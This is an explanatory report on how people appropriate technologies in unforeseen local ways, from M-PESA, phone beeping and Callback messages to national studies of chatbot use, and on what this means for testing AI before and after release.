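# Unanticipated Local Uses of AI and What They Mean for Evaluation and Monitoring

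## What is appropriation, and how is AI tested before and after release?

In January 2023 Juan Manuel Padilla, a judge in the Colombian city of Cartagena, had to decide whether a health insurer must cover the full cost of an autistic child's treatment. Padilla asked ChatGPT, a chatbot that the American company OpenAI had released two months earlier, several legal questions and copied its answers into the ruling. Padilla's stated aim was to save drafting time, after checking the answers. OpenAI had built ChatGPT for general conversation, not as a legal reference work for Cartagena's courts or any others.

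Scholars of technology say that users appropriate a technology when they fit it to their own purposes and circumstances, sometimes in ways its designers did not foresee. The best-documented cases involve mobile phones in Africa, Asia and Latin America. For example, the Kenyan payment service M-PESA was designed for repaying small loans, but its first customers used it to send money home. Users may be appropriating AI in the same way, which would be a problem for the people who test AI systems because they must decide in advance what to test for.

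Appropriation differs from adoption, which means only that people take up a product, but the two can be connected, as they were in South Korea. Between the first and second halves of 2025, the share of working-age South Koreans using generative AI (programs that produce text, pictures or code on request) rose from 25.9% to 30.7%. This increase in adoption was the largest of any country in Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025*. Microsoft credits government policy, newer models' better Korean, and a craze in April 2025 for pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation house. The craze was a light-hearted form of appropriation, which the adoption figure alone would not have revealed. Microsoft's data suggest that many people who came for the pictures went on to try other things.

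Misuse is the use of a system with intent to harm or deceive. Breaking a provider's rules is not in itself misuse. Failure is harm or poor service that occurs even though the user meant no harm. The same appropriation can lead to either. If ChatGPT had misstated Colombian insurance law and Padilla had missed the error, the child's family would have suffered a failure. A lawyer who used the chatbot to invent a precedent and then knowingly cited it to the court would have committed misuse.

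### The user in the designer's mind

The term appropriation builds on an older idea from technology studies, that designers build assumptions about users into the things they make. The French sociologist Madeleine Akrich called these assumptions a script, which users may follow or depart from. A phone's contact list, for example, is designed for someone who can read names. Joginder Kaur, a 54-year-old woman in rural Punjab with no formal schooling, marks her contacts with emojis instead, a bird for one person and a heart for another. CASTAC's *Domesticating Affordances*, an essay on an anthropology blog, describes her case and draws on five years of fieldwork among rural Indian women. An affordance is an action that a technology makes possible, and domestication is the slower process of working the technology into daily life. Kaur's workaround takes effort, because she has to remember which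 emoji stands for whom and adjust when the phone's software changes.

Departures from the script can also hurt people. In the villages the essay describes, relatives and neighbours use WhatsApp's "last seen" and online indicators to keep watch on women. Kajal, a 16-year-old in the coal belt of Jharkhand, faces ridicule for being online too much, and a woman who hides the indicator invites new questions about what she has to hide. The watchers use the feature as it normally works, but for their own purpose.

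Unforeseen use is hard to define for a chatbot. The program accepts any text, so OpenAI's staff could hardly have been surprised that somebody asked about the law. It matters more whether anyone built or tested the program with that use in mind. "Assumed use" is a handy term for the users, tasks, language and surroundings that a designer or evaluator has in mind when building a product or a test.

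A model also acquires its abilities from training data, which a few languages dominate. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* argues that this dependence on training data increases the risk of "contextual mismatches" between an AI system and the place where people use it. In the World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), Indermit Gill, the Bank's chief economist, called AI more context-specific than electricity or the internet. That is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it makes sense because electricity does the same work on either side of a border, while an answer about insurance law can be right in one country and wrong in the next.

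### From threat model to release decision

Pre-deployment evaluation tests an AI model before release to learn what it can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards work. When evaluators fear serious harm, they start with a threat model, an explicit description of who or what could cause harm with a system, how, and to whom.

Suppose evaluators worry that a person with no scientific training could make a poison with a model's help. The actor is the untrained person, the route is a set of instructions plus advice when a step goes wrong, and the victims are whoever the poisoner can reach. The evaluators use this account to design an experiment that tests whether the model gets a novice past the steps where novices usually fail. They write tasks that stand in for those steps, run the model on them, and compare the score with a threshold they set beforehand. If the score falls below the threshold,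 this risk gives the company no reason to delay release. If it falls above, the company can add safeguards and test those too, limit the model to vetted customers, or hold it back.

Several kinds of test inform such a decision. A capability test measures the most a model can do when someone tries hard to draw it out. A behaviour test measures what the model tends to do in ordinary situations or ones that invite misbehaviour, such as whether it flatters the user or makes things up. A safeguard test measures whether refusals, filters and account checks hold against a person determined to get round them.

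For much of this work, evaluators rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that lets anyone compare models. The Korean college entrance exam has served as one. In figures compiled by Microsoft, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 16 on it, GPT-4o 75 and GPT-5 100. These scores are good evidence that newer models handle Korean far better, but they don't show what Koreans will do with the models. Red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately search for harmful or faulty behaviour, is more open-ended because red teamers can follow any lead they find. Even so, they tend to rely on their instructions and their own experience to decide where to look.

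Evaluators assume a use at every step, because they have to choose an actor, a language, a task and a standard of success. These choices matter little for the poison, since the chemistry is the same in Lagos as in London, but they matter a great deal for a judge with questions about Colombian health insurance. A high score on an American bar exam would have been a poor guide to the quality of the answers Padilla got.

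### Watching a model after release

Post-deployment monitoring means collecting and analysing evidence about how people use a released model and the effects of that use. The evidence includes providers' conversation records, complaints, incident reports, surveys, and observations by researchers who spend time with users, as the fieldworker in Punjab did. Testing before release can prevent harms, but mostly those that somebody thought to look for. Monitoring can find uses that nobody anticipated, though it comes too late to protect the first people affected.

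OpenAI publishes some evidence of this kind. In *From asking to doing* (2026), its economists sorted ChatGPT messages into categories and compared countries. Multimedia requests, such as making or analysing pictures, accounted for 7.8% of messages worldwide and for more than one in ten in Brazil and Colombia. These figures show a local difference, but they do not show whether the pictures were for shop advertisements, school projects or forged payment receipts, for example. They also cover only accounts that individuals generally manage for themselves, which leaves out ChatGPT use through an employer's account.

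Developers have no record of some uses of their models. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, so anyone with suitable computers can run or alter a copy. Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek use in Africa is two to four times the level in other regions, and attributes this partly to a free chatbot and to partnerships with firms such as the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. DeepSeek can record what people type into its own chatbot, but not what they type into a copy that a business in Nairobi runs on its own machines.

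### The question and the places it concerns

The central question is whether tests designed around the uses that Western laboratories imagine overlook local forms of misuse and failures that depend on local conditions such as language, law or a shared phone. The question is also whether they overlook benefits, which a test for danger cannot detect.

Benefits are easy to neglect. Someone who knows the risks of using a chatbot in a courtroom, but not how many months of waiting it might save, cannot judge whether restricting it would do more good than harm. Evidence of benefit is scarce even in well-studied fields. The World Bank found that only 0.2% of articles on the use of AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care.

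Sceptics of local testing can reply that people in most countries want much the same things from a chatbot. OpenAI's data give this some support, since practical guidance, writing and information-seeking are the leading uses worldwide. Sceptics can also argue that the gravest dangers, such as mass poisoning, barely vary from place to place. If both points hold, local testing would add some detail to what evaluators already know, at some expense, and they might do better to focus on the dangers that everyone shares.

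"Western" is shorthand for laboratories and evaluators based mainly in the United States and Europe. "Global South" is a loose name for low- and middle-income countries, mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America. Neither label is a good guide to how many people use AI. In Microsoft's table for late 2025, 64.0% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used AI, the highest share in the world, compared with 60.9% in Singapore, 28.3% in the United States and 27.0% in Jordan. South Africa, at 21.1%, was ahead of Japan, and Cambodia was at 5.1%.

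Differences within a country can matter just as much, and the World Bank warns that AI could widen them. Kaur and Kajal both live in rural India. Kaur gets by on a basic phone with her birds and hearts, while Kajal hopes to become an influencer and handles her family's online orders because her parents rely on her to use the smartphone. India's national figure of 15.7% is an average that includes both households and Bangalore's software engineers. It is better to name the country, and often the group within it, than to speak of the South.

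In the second quarter of 2026, about 16.2% of working-age people in the Global South used generative AI, compared with 28.8% in the Global North and 18.8% worldwide. These are Microsoft's figures, as reported by the Chinese technology news site IT之家 in *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). These rates imply that roughly four-fifths of the world's working-age people live in the South, as do about two-thirds of the people who use generative AI.

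Microsoft finds that the gap in generative AI use between the Global North and South is still widening, while OpenAI reports that countries with low adoption are catching up. The two companies use different measures, as Microsoft estimates the share of people who use any generative AI product and OpenAI counts ChatGPT messages per person.

The estimates are also rough. Microsoft starts from usage data on its own products and adjusts for people's access to devices and for use on mobile phones, as Misra, Wang and colleagues explain in *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025). The estimates therefore depend heavily on these adjustments in countries where most people go online by phone. In the table for late 2025, twelve West African countries, including Nigeria and Niger, have the same value of 9.3%, which looks like a single regional estimate.

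Kenya is a more striking case. *Kenya Records World's Highest AI Usage at 97.5%* (Whitehead, 2026) compares a survey in which 97.5% of online adults reported using an AI tool in the past month with another major report that put the country at 8.7%. Part of the gap arises because the survey covers only people who are online, whereas Microsoft divides by the whole working-age population. Microsoft's own figure for Kenya in late 2025 was 8.1%. But this difference could explain the whole gap only if fewer than one in ten working-age Kenyans were online, and far more are. Either the two sources count different things as AI, or at least one of their estimates is badly wrong.

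## What happened when communities repurposed mobile phones?

The most often retold story about mobile phones also comes from Kenya, where estimates of AI use differ so widely. In this story, M-PESA's customers turned a loan-repayment service into a way to send money home, which is only half right. Nick Hughes, who started the project at the British telecoms company Vodafone, and Susie Lonie, who ran it in Nairobi, give a fuller account in *M-PESA* (2007).

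### The M-PESA pilot

Hughes won nearly £1 million from a British government fund for widening access to financial services, and Vodafone matched it. The project's first customers came from Faulu Kenya, a microfinance lender, which makes small loans to people banks seldom serve. Faulu's borrowers, mostly small traders, met every week in groups of about twenty and handed cash to a treasurer. The treasurer took it to a bank, sometimes on a long bus ride with other members as bodyguards. With M-PESA, a borrower could instead hand cash to a shop that sold airtime (prepaid calling credit), receive the same sum as electronic money on a phone, and pay the treasurer by text message.

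The pilot began on 11 October 2005 with eight shops and nearly 500 borrowers across central Nairobi, a Nairobi slum, and the market town of Thika. Each borrower received a free phone and a few dollars of credit. Borrowers could also withdraw cash and send money to one another. These transfers were part of the design, but people used them in unexpected ways.

Lonie's team monitored the payments on a web page and saw patterns that loan repayment could not explain. They guessed at the reasons at first, then sent researchers to ask. Some of the larger businesses were using M-PESA as an overnight safe, because the banks closed before the airtime shops did. Travellers deposited cash in one pilot area and withdrew it in another a few hours later so they would not have to carry it on the road. Traders paid each other for goods. Some borrowers repaid other people's loans in return for services. Some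 took cash from colleagues who had not learned to use the phone, or had sold it, and made the payment for them. One woman sent her husband his bus fare home after he was robbed.

None of these uses needed a new function. People who used M-PESA as an overnight safe deposited their money and withdrew it the next day, and travellers deposited theirs before a bus journey and withdrew it afterwards. A trial that checked only whether borrowers could repay loans by phone would have produced a good result for M-PESA without revealing any of these uses.

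A month or two into the pilot, the team let customers buy airtime with their electronic money. Some customers resold it informally. Others sent it to relatives upcountry as a kind of remittance. The pilot had only eight shops, all in or near Nairobi, so relatives in distant villages had nowhere to turn electronic money into cash. That is probably why people sent airtime, which relatives could use anywhere their phones worked.

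Repayment by phone caused problems for Faulu. Borrowers had less reason to come to the weekly meetings, and attendance fell. Lenders disagree about the value of such meetings, but Faulu believed in them and found the drop disturbing. Cracknell (2015), whose consultancy, MicroSave, helped train the pilot's customers, explains in *The Safaricom M-PESA Pilot Test* that Faulu's paperwork also grew. Some borrowers still paid in cash, so the groups had to keep and reconcile two sets of records. Others paid through a fellow member's phone, just as they used to send cash with one another, and each such payment needed extra entries in Faulu's books.

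The pilot officially ended in May 2006. Hughes and Lonie concluded that a national launch with a microfinance lender would be too complex. Cracknell adds that the shops would have struggled to earn enough from loan repayments alone. At a workshop, the commercial staff of Safaricom, the Vodafone group's Kenyan network, chose the slogan "Send Money Home". Lonie explains this choice more by everyday life than by the pilot's records. Practically every Kenyan she worked with sent money to relatives in the country, often by hiding it in a parcel on a bus or giving it to someone travelling that way.

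Safaricom launched M-PESA in March 2007 without the group repayment system that had been at the centre of the pilot. The service handled deposits, withdrawals, transfers between people, and airtime. More than 20,000 customers registered in the first month, and a million within six months, according to the anthropologist Bill Maurer. CGAP, an organisation that promotes access to finance, later counted nearly 7 million customers, whose average transaction was about $20. People also continued to use the service as an overnight safe. *Mobile Money* (Maurer 2012) describes customers saving up their credit instead of passing it on.

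Customers played a smaller part in this than the popular story suggests. They showed that M-PESA was useful well beyond loans, but managers already had a transfer function and then chose which use to sell. Both accounts of the pilot also come from people who worked on it and had good reason to present it as a model of listening to customers.

### Beeping

Beeping means ringing someone's phone and hanging up before anyone can answer. No phone company chose or sold the practice. Ghanaians call it flashing, and Ethiopians call it a *miskin*, or pitiful, call.

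Beeping works because networks don't charge for unanswered calls, but the recipient's phone still displays and stores the caller's number. In most of the world the caller pays for the whole call, so someone short of credit can beep a friend to ask for a call back at the friend's expense, or use the beep itself as a free signal. Beeping would have saved much less in the United States, where people long paid for incoming calls as well.

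Jonathan Donner, a Microsoft researcher, interviewed phone users in Kigali, Rwanda. He found three kinds of beep, according to a summary by the design researcher Jan Chipchase. A callback beep asks the other person to ring back. A pre-negotiated beep stands for a message the two people agreed on beforehand, such as "pick me up now". A relational beep is a greeting that means only that the caller is thinking of the other person.

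All three look identical on the screen, so people rely on rules to tell them apart. Scientific American's *Rules of beeping*, which contains extracts from Donner's work, gives four. The richer person pays for the call. Friends and relatives of similar means can beep each other when their credit runs out. Nobody should beep when asking for a favour, or beep too much. Patrick, who sold live chickens to hotels and restaurants, always rang his customers because he wanted their orders. Filicien, a student, said that a man pursuing a woman must call, and should borrow a friend's phone if he has no airtime. Innocent, who ran a rubbish-collection business, bought used handsets for his workers and gave them just enough credit to beep him.

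In Rwanda, the rules even changed the value of a phone number. A special prefix marked customers who paid by monthly contract. It began as a status symbol, but it also let people see which customers could afford to ring back. Some contract customers received so many beeps that they hid their numbers.

The practice was common. In *missed calls beeping flashing a universal strategy* (2007), the Asian research group LIRNEasia reproduces a Reuters report citing studies in which beeps made up between 20% and more than 30% of calls made in Africa. The marketing chief of Zain's Sudanese network said that it carried about 355 million calls a day and another 130 million missed calls that it could not bill for. Poverty explains much of this, but not all. When LIRNEasia surveyed phone owners in India, Pakistan, the Philippines, Sri Lanka and Thailand, it found that better-off people beeped about as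 much as poorer ones.

### From beeps to free messages

African networks responded to beeping with services that did the same job but cost the networks less. Safaricom let customers send five free call-back requests a day and told them to "Stop Flashing! Ask Nicely". Zain planned to route such requests through a cheaper channel than the one for voice calls. MTN introduced four ready-made messages, including "Can't talk now. Please text me". Chipchase wondered whether these were an improvement, given how many things a beep can mean.

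In South Africa, MTN called its version Callback. A customer dialled a code and a friend's number, and the friend received a message asking for a call. The message included ten characters of free text, meant for the sender's name. Each customer could send five messages a day but change the text only once. MTN promoted the service for emergencies, such as running out of airtime.

People in the rural Eastern Cape, one of South Africa's poorest regions, used those ten characters to send free text messages. In *Please call ME.N.U.4EVER*, Bidwell, Lalmas and colleagues collected examples from 16 people in the village of Lwandile. Some used the space for their names, as MTN intended. Others wrote NO.AIRTIME or IM.SICK, and a 35-year-old woman wrote @HOME to tell someone that she was safe. A young man told a girlfriend U.R.MINE. To save space, senders dropped letters, replaced blanks with full stops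 and abbreviated isiXhosa, the local language. About a fifth of the messages expressed affection or kept up a friendship.

Many of these messages did not ask for a call, and the recipients understood that. Younger people said that only 20% of recipients rang them back, while 30% of those who replied sent a Callback. Because of the limit of one text a day, young people also took to writing a message for a lover or a friend and sending their mothers the same one, knowing that their mothers would see only a request to ring and would not read the rest.

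Callback would have failed a conventional usability test, because customers had to remember strings of symbols and digits and the system gave them no feedback. Yet about a quarter of the people interviewed gave ease of use as a reason for liking it. Bidwell and colleagues concluded that the usual measures are based on the assumption that people want to spend as little time as possible communicating, which was not how these villagers judged Callback. Sixteen people are too few to show how common this was elsewhere. The interviews also took place over Christmas and New Year, although later diary studies suggested that the pattern was normal.

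### Three modes and a cycle

François Bar, Francis Pisani and Matthew Weber proposed a general scheme for such practices in a 2007 working paper. They took the scheme's terms from Latin America's long experience of adapting what colonisers brought. Near Future Laboratory's *Design As Consumption and Cannibalism* (2008), which reports a talk by Bar, explains the comparison with three examples. Colonial churches had carvings of tropical fruit and feathers alongside Christian figures, creole musicians combined African and European styles, and the Tupi of Brazil ate their enemies, including a Portuguese bishop, to take on their power.

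The corresponding ways of appropriating a phone involve increasing conflict with the company that supplies it:

| Mode | What users do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Baroquization (or baroque layering) | Personalise the phone with options the maker provides | Changing the ringtone |
| Creolization | Recombine or reprogram parts of the technology to do something new | Beeping to avoid paying for a call |
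| Cannibalism | Set themselves against the supplier, or against the power relations built into the technology | Brazilian prisoners using phones to run scams and direct riots |

*Baroque, creolization, cannibalism and technology adoption* (Nova, 2008) quotes the definitions. The examples come from *Do "celular pai-de-santo" ao "celular-orelhão"* (Silva, 2010), a study of a poor hillside neighbourhood in Florianópolis, Brazil. Silva stresses that the modes are ideal types and can mix in practice. For example, Joginder Kaur's emoji contacts use a feature the makers provided, as in baroquization, but for a new purpose, which is closer to creolization.

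The scheme ranks uses by how much they trouble the supplier, which is a poor guide to how much harm they do. A customer who unlocks a handset to escape one network's prices defies that company but may hurt nobody else. Prisoners who swindle strangers by phone greatly harm their victims, but the network earns money from every call. Dey, Newman and Pendergast (2011), in *Analysing appropriation and usability in social and occupational lives*, instead criticise the scheme for leaving out people who try a technology and give it up.

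In Bar's account, a company rolls out a product, users appropriate it, and the company then tries to reclaim it by co-opting the new use, adapting the product to it, or blocking it. Mobile money is partly a case of co-option. People were already sending each other airtime as a substitute for cash, and Maurer reports that this trade inspired the developers of mobile-money services. Call-me services are an adaptation to beeping. Companies block uses through licence terms and technical locks.

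This cycle can continue. Bidwell and colleagues think MTN may have created Callback to reduce beeping. If so, villagers in the Eastern Cape appropriated a service that was itself a response to an earlier appropriation. Even a supplier that had studied beeping closely and designed a replacement would have had to study how people used the replacement.

### Stretching airtime in Ghana

In *Managing the cost of mobile communication in Ghana*, Araba Sey is sceptical of celebrating these practices as human ingenuity. Between June 2006 and January 2007, Sey interviewed phone users, payphone operators and company managers in and around Accra and near Kumasi, and then surveyed 197 people. Calls cost 10 to 22 cents a minute when the minimum wage was about two dollars a day, and most of the practices Sey recorded were ways to make airtime last.

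Of the phone owners surveyed, 62% had two or more SIM cards. They swapped cards to call each friend on that friend's own network. The practice began as a way around poor connections between networks and continued because it was cheaper. Young people saved their long conversations for after 11 pm, when some networks offered free calls. Unofficial sources told Sey that two networks wanted to end these offers because they reduced daytime revenue, though a manager at one of them denied it. Respondents mostly flashed friends, with 45% doing so at least once a day, and 73% never flashed anyone for business or work.

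The networks let customers transfer small amounts of airtime electronically because this saved the cost of printing and importing prepaid cards. The service was popular, and customers also used it to share phones, which Sey calls unexpected. For example, Akua, a trader, lent her handset to her mother's caretaker on condition that the caretaker first put airtime on it.

Sey argues that such practices are symptoms of a problem, and that people who celebrate them uncritically may overlook the remedy, which is cheaper calls. Ghana's street payphones support this view. Entrepreneurs sold calls on mobile phones, and they did well while few people had their own phones and airtime came in large amounts. Then subscriptions rose and small transfers made airtime easier to share. One city operator's weekly sales fell from $212 in October 2004 to $33 in July 2006. Most of the use ended when the problem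 eased, so a test designed around the payphones of 2004 would have been out of date within two years.

### When the new use does harm

Appropriation can serve harmful ends as well as good ones. Public Sphere Project's *appropriating technology* notes that white supremacists could also describe themselves as marginalised people putting the internet to their own use. Bar, Pisani and Weber included the phones that set off the bombs on Madrid's trains in 2004 among their cases of cannibalism.

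Other harms grew out of ordinary customs and may not have been intended. In Bangladesh, young bachelors dialled random numbers in the hope of finding a match, according to Dey and colleagues. People in Papua New Guinea did the same to find "phone friends". Limn's *customer care* describes how persistent calls from unknown numbers became a common public complaint there and a strong argument for a law requiring everyone to register their SIM cards. Mandatory registration began in 2016.

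*Mobile Phone Appropriation in the Favelas of Rio de Janeiro* (de Souza e Silva, Sutko et al., 2011) describes how residents of the favelas, the city's poor informal settlements, used "subversive or illegal tactics" to get access to phones they could not otherwise afford. Silva likewise found that people in Florianópolis obtained calling credit illegally.

Mobile-money fraud grew out of the same everyday practices. In Ghana, people who mistyped a number sometimes sent airtime to a stranger, then rang to ask for it back. Osei, a farmer, told Sey about being overjoyed at such windfalls and returning them only when able to afford it. Fraudsters fake this kind of mistake by sending a text message that imitates a mobile-money service's payment notice, then ringing to say they sent the money by accident. A customer who does not check the balance then sends the fraudster money to return a payment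 that never arrived.

The con works because people trust the text message, but shop assistants in the M-PESA pilot had to learn that trust. At first they hesitated to hand over cash on the strength of a text. Lonie visited the shops daily and helped with withdrawals until the assistants grew used to it. Mobile money could not have worked without this trust, and fraudsters later exploited the same trust in customers. The pilot also exposed a security weakness, because several assistants in each shop shared one phone and one PIN. Before the national launch, the team gave each assistant a separate identity and PIN.

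### How typical are these cases?

M-PESA is famous because it succeeded. Earlier services in the Philippines and Zambia are discussed far less often, although Cracknell notes that people regarded them as successes at the time. Vodafone took M-PESA to other countries assuming that the Kenyan solution would work almost anywhere, but it did not. In Afghanistan, for instance, the offer that caught on was salary payments to workers in remote places. Maurer, who spent over five years among the people building mobile money, describes how stories about profit and wider access to finance helped create a market for it, and people who need to attract partners and money have little reason to tell stories about services that didn't interest customers.

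Researchers are also selective about which uses they study. De Souza e Silva, Duarte and Damasceno (2017) observe in *Creative Appropriations in Hybrid Spaces* that studies of phones in developing countries often concentrate on economic development and on the gap between people with and without digital access. This focus leaves out, for example, the Brazilian artists who have made work with mobile phones since the early 2000s. Inventions that do not fit a story about poverty therefore get too little attention, while successful ones get too much.

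Much phone use was also what the designers intended. If beeps made up 20% to 30% of African calls, most of the rest were attempts to talk to somebody. Almost all the phone owners Bidwell and colleagues surveyed made ordinary calls. Dey and colleagues lent phones to fifty farmers in Bangladesh and found that ordinary obstacles held them back, including unfamiliar English terms, poor translations into Bengali, limited literacy and the cost of credit. Some farmers dropped out of the trial.

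What counts as an intended use changes over time. Dey and colleagues describe text messaging as an accident, since its designers wanted a quiet way to tell customers about voicemail and account details. Texting had become a standard paid product by the time MTN's customers were squeezing messages into ten characters to avoid paying for it.

Nobody has counted the new uses of phones that died out, so we cannot tell from the phone record how often users depart from a designer's plans or how often the result matters. The record does show that such departures can be large, as when one practice takes up a quarter of a network's calls.

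### How the unplanned uses came to light

Companies could see early signs of several of these practices in their records, but could seldom explain them from the records alone. Zain could count its missed calls, but it couldn't tell from the count which were requests for help, which were greetings, and which were calls someone had failed to answer. In Ghana, the number of subscriptions overstated the number of subscribers because so many people owned several SIM cards. Sey learned this by asking people what they carried.

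Early in the M-PESA pilot, customers kept losing their SIM cards but not their phones. The design had assumed that borrowers needed a phone, and nobody questioned this until the number of replacement cards grew. Lonie's team then learned that perhaps half the borrowers had already owned one. They left the free phone at home, carried the M-PESA card in a wallet, and dropped it while swapping cards. After the team moved the accounts to the customers' own numbers, losses almost stopped and people began to use the service more.

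Questionnaires helped when local people contributed to them. Nicola Bidwell lived in the Eastern Cape for most of the project, and her team recruited young villagers as researchers and held workshops with them before writing any questions. The survey asked about Callback by name, and nearly everyone said they used it. *Please call ME.N.U.4EVER* (Bidwell, Lamas and colleagues), another version of the paper, explains that these answers and the villagers' comments led the team to ask how often people sent Callbacks, and then to study the messages themselves. The survey still had gaps. It offered eight uses to choose from and invited people to add others, but no one mentioned deliberate missed calls, although the researchers knew that people in the area made them.

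People may not mention a habit because they think it unimportant or don't know what it is called. In Bangladesh, the researcher asked farmers to show how they used their phones as well as describe it. Bidwell's team learned partly by observation that mothers received messages they did not read. A log of Callbacks could not have revealed this, because it would record only that a message was sent and delivered.

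All these methods depend on users being willing to explain what they do. A trader who keeps the day's takings in M-PESA overnight has no need to hide it, but a prisoner who runs a scam has strong reasons for secrecy. The nuisance calls in Papua New Guinea became a public issue because the people who received them complained.

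## What do people outside the wealthy West use AI for?

The M-PESA team found odd patterns in its customers' payment records and used interviews to explain them. Chatbot records often include the explanation, because people type their reasons along with their requests. But most of these records belong to the companies that run the chatbots, which publish percentages rather than conversations. Researchers can obtain conversations through data donation, in which users choose to share their own records.

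### Donated histories from four countries

For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people, 557 of them in India, 246 in Brazil, 243 in Nigeria and 206 in Pakistan. They recruited participants through Clickworker, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Participants downloaded their complete ChatGPT history, and a program on their device removed names and contact details before they uploaded it. The conversations run from December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, to February 2026.

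A language model sorted the conversations into work, coursework and personal use, following instructions written by Anthropic. Personal use, which covers everything other than work and coursework, made up 55.0% of conversations in Nigeria, 55.4% in Pakistan, 61.5% in India and 63.7% in Brazil. Work and coursework each accounted for about a fifth of all conversations. The labels are fairly reliable, since one of the researchers independently labelled 194 conversations and agreed with the model on 88% of them.

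Roy Chowdhury and Garimella first sorted all these conversations by topic, using OpenAI's fixed list of 24 categories. Practical guidance made up 28.8%, information-seeking 22.0% and writing 21.5%, similar to OpenAI's worldwide figures. On this evidence alone, people in the four countries seem to use ChatGPT much as everyone else does.

They then ran bottom-up discovery separately for each country, using software to group similar conversations and naming the groups afterwards. The countries no longer looked alike. The largest group was translation between Urdu and English in Pakistan (7.2% of conversations), and health and wellness in India (8.0%) and Brazil (9.2%). Earning money online accounted for 5.7% of conversations in India and 5.9% in Pakistan, current affairs for 7.0% in Nigeria, and self-reflection and emotional conversations for 5.5% in Brazil. Religious questions were prominent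 only in Nigeria and Pakistan.

Some of these uses have their own category in OpenAI's list of 24, including translation, health and self-care, and personal reflection, but religion and online earning do not. The translation category doesn't show which languages people translate between. Even more detail is lost when OpenAI merges the 24 categories into broad groups for publication, because "practical guidance" can then cover questions about symptoms, prayer or making money from YouTube videos.

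The groups can also mislead because a use may exist in a country without forming a large group there. Religion, for example, is missing from Brazil's list, but one Brazilian participant pasted in a verse of scripture, asked for an explanation, and described how poor health was making it hard to prepare for a religious role.

### Telling the chatbot more

That Brazilian conversation combines a personal disclosure with a request, and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella think such conversations are becoming more common. They used another of OpenAI's schemes, which sorts conversations by whether the user is asking for information, getting the chatbot to do a task, or expressing feelings or views. By the end of the period, the model labelled roughly a fifth of conversations in each country as expressing feelings or views.

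New users with different habits could have caused this rise, so the researchers also followed individuals. They compared the first three active months of 449 people with their last three, typically 20 months later. The share of expressing conversations rose by 13.7 percentage points on average and rose for 81% of these people. Asking fell by 10.6 points and doing by 3.0.

The labels for "expressing" are much less reliable than those for work and coursework. The human reader agreed with the model on only 35% of the conversations it labelled as expressing (a precision of 0.35). The model also missed some conversations that the reader counted as expressing, but far fewer than it wrongly included. With those error rates, a measured share of 20% would correspond to a true share of about 9%.

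Many of the errors were conversations in which someone disclosed something personal while asking for help. One of the researchers read 400 of the conversations labelled "expressing", 100 from each country, and found that few consisted of emotion alone. An Indian user described a long-distance relationship at length, then asked whether the age gap would be acceptable in India. A Nigerian user had paid an online seller a large sum, heard nothing more, and wanted to know what to do. There may therefore be a real rise in how much people reveal when they ask for something. People may have learned that more detail brings better answers, or newer versions of ChatGPT may encourage them to share more.

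OpenAI would count many of these conversations differently. Its *Signals individual data* (2026) defines "expressing" as sharing views or feelings without seeking information or action. The Nigerian buyer's message would therefore count as "asking", and the statistics would not record the worry in it.

Language also makes these conversations harder to study. In India, 68.7% of expressing conversations were in English, compared with 88.6% of those in which people gave the chatbot a task. Most of this gap arises because people discuss different subjects in different languages, but in some cases the language differed even within a subject. In Nigeria, about half of the expressing conversations in the greetings and small talk group were in English, compared with 90% of the other conversations in that group. These figures are rough because the software often misidentifies Hindi and Urdu written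 in Latin letters.

Clickworker's members are an unusual group because they are comfortable online, mostly good at English, and used to earning small amounts of money on the internet. This probably inflates the share of questions about online earning. Men made up 77% of the Indian sample, and half the Pakistani participants were 24 or younger. None of these percentages represents a whole country. The changes within individuals are more reliable evidence, but only about the participants.

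### Schoolwork on Copilot

In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, Daepp and Slaughter (2026) studied a much wider sample and found a different leading use. They analysed 686,722 conversations that 54,841 people in 227 countries and territories had with Copilot, Microsoft's free chatbot, from April to September 2024. The sample excludes anyone with fewer than five conversations, so it describes early adopters who returned to the chatbot.

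The researchers included at most 250 users from each country so that the largest markets would not dominate the sample. They took their categories from economists who study how people spend their time: schooling, paid work, household tasks, personal care (which includes health) and leisure. Schooling was the most common use in two-thirds of countries.

Using Copilot mainly for schooling was also more common in poorer countries. The rank correlation between national income and the share of people who used it this way was −0.64, where −1 would mean that the share always fell as income rose. For leisure, the correlation was 0.69. Early research on the internet found roughly the opposite, with better-off people spending more time on email and news and worse-off people spending more on entertainment.

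Daepp and Slaughter offer three explanations for this pattern. Students may be the first to adopt AI in any country, and poorer countries were at an earlier stage of adoption. People in richer countries may have paid for other chatbots to use at work, so that work would not appear in Copilot's records. Or people in poorer countries may need more help with learning. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations. If the first is correct, the pattern would be temporary.

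Both studies find that people use chatbots heavily for studying, which accounts of AI as an office tool tend to leave out. They disagree about the leading use partly because they count differently. If someone had four conversations about homework, three about films and three about health, Daepp and Slaughter would count that person once, under schooling, while Roy Chowdhury and Garimella would count ten conversations, six of them personal. The difference matters because people who use Copilot for schooling often use it mainly for that. Of those who ever used it for schooling, 57.8% did so in most of their conversations, compared with 31.4% for leisure.

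The studies also cover different products, years and people, so their percentages would probably differ even if the researchers had counted the same way.

In a sample of a million Claude conversations from one week in November 2025, Anthropic (2026) found that coursework was most common in the poorest countries and personal use in the richest. Anthropic suggests this is because personal uses spread as more kinds of people join, homework fits within the limits of a free account, and people in rich countries have more spare time and steadier internet connections.

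The two companies' data differ on work use, however, which was more common in poorer countries on Copilot and in richer ones on Claude. Paid subscriptions could explain both results. If office workers in rich countries pay for a better chatbot, their work will appear in Claude's records and be missing from those of a free product.

### Three answers for India

Estimates for a single country vary just as widely. India has figures from three sources for the share of chatbot use that is for work:

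| Source | Whose use | Work | Coursework | Personal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roy Chowdhury and Garimella | 557 Clickworker members on ChatGPT, 2022–2026 | 18.5% | About 20% | 61.5% |
| OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* (2026) | Individual ChatGPT accounts, late 2025 | About 35% | Not separated | Not separated |
| Anthropic | Claude users, one week in November 2025 | 51.3% | 20.9% | 27.8% |

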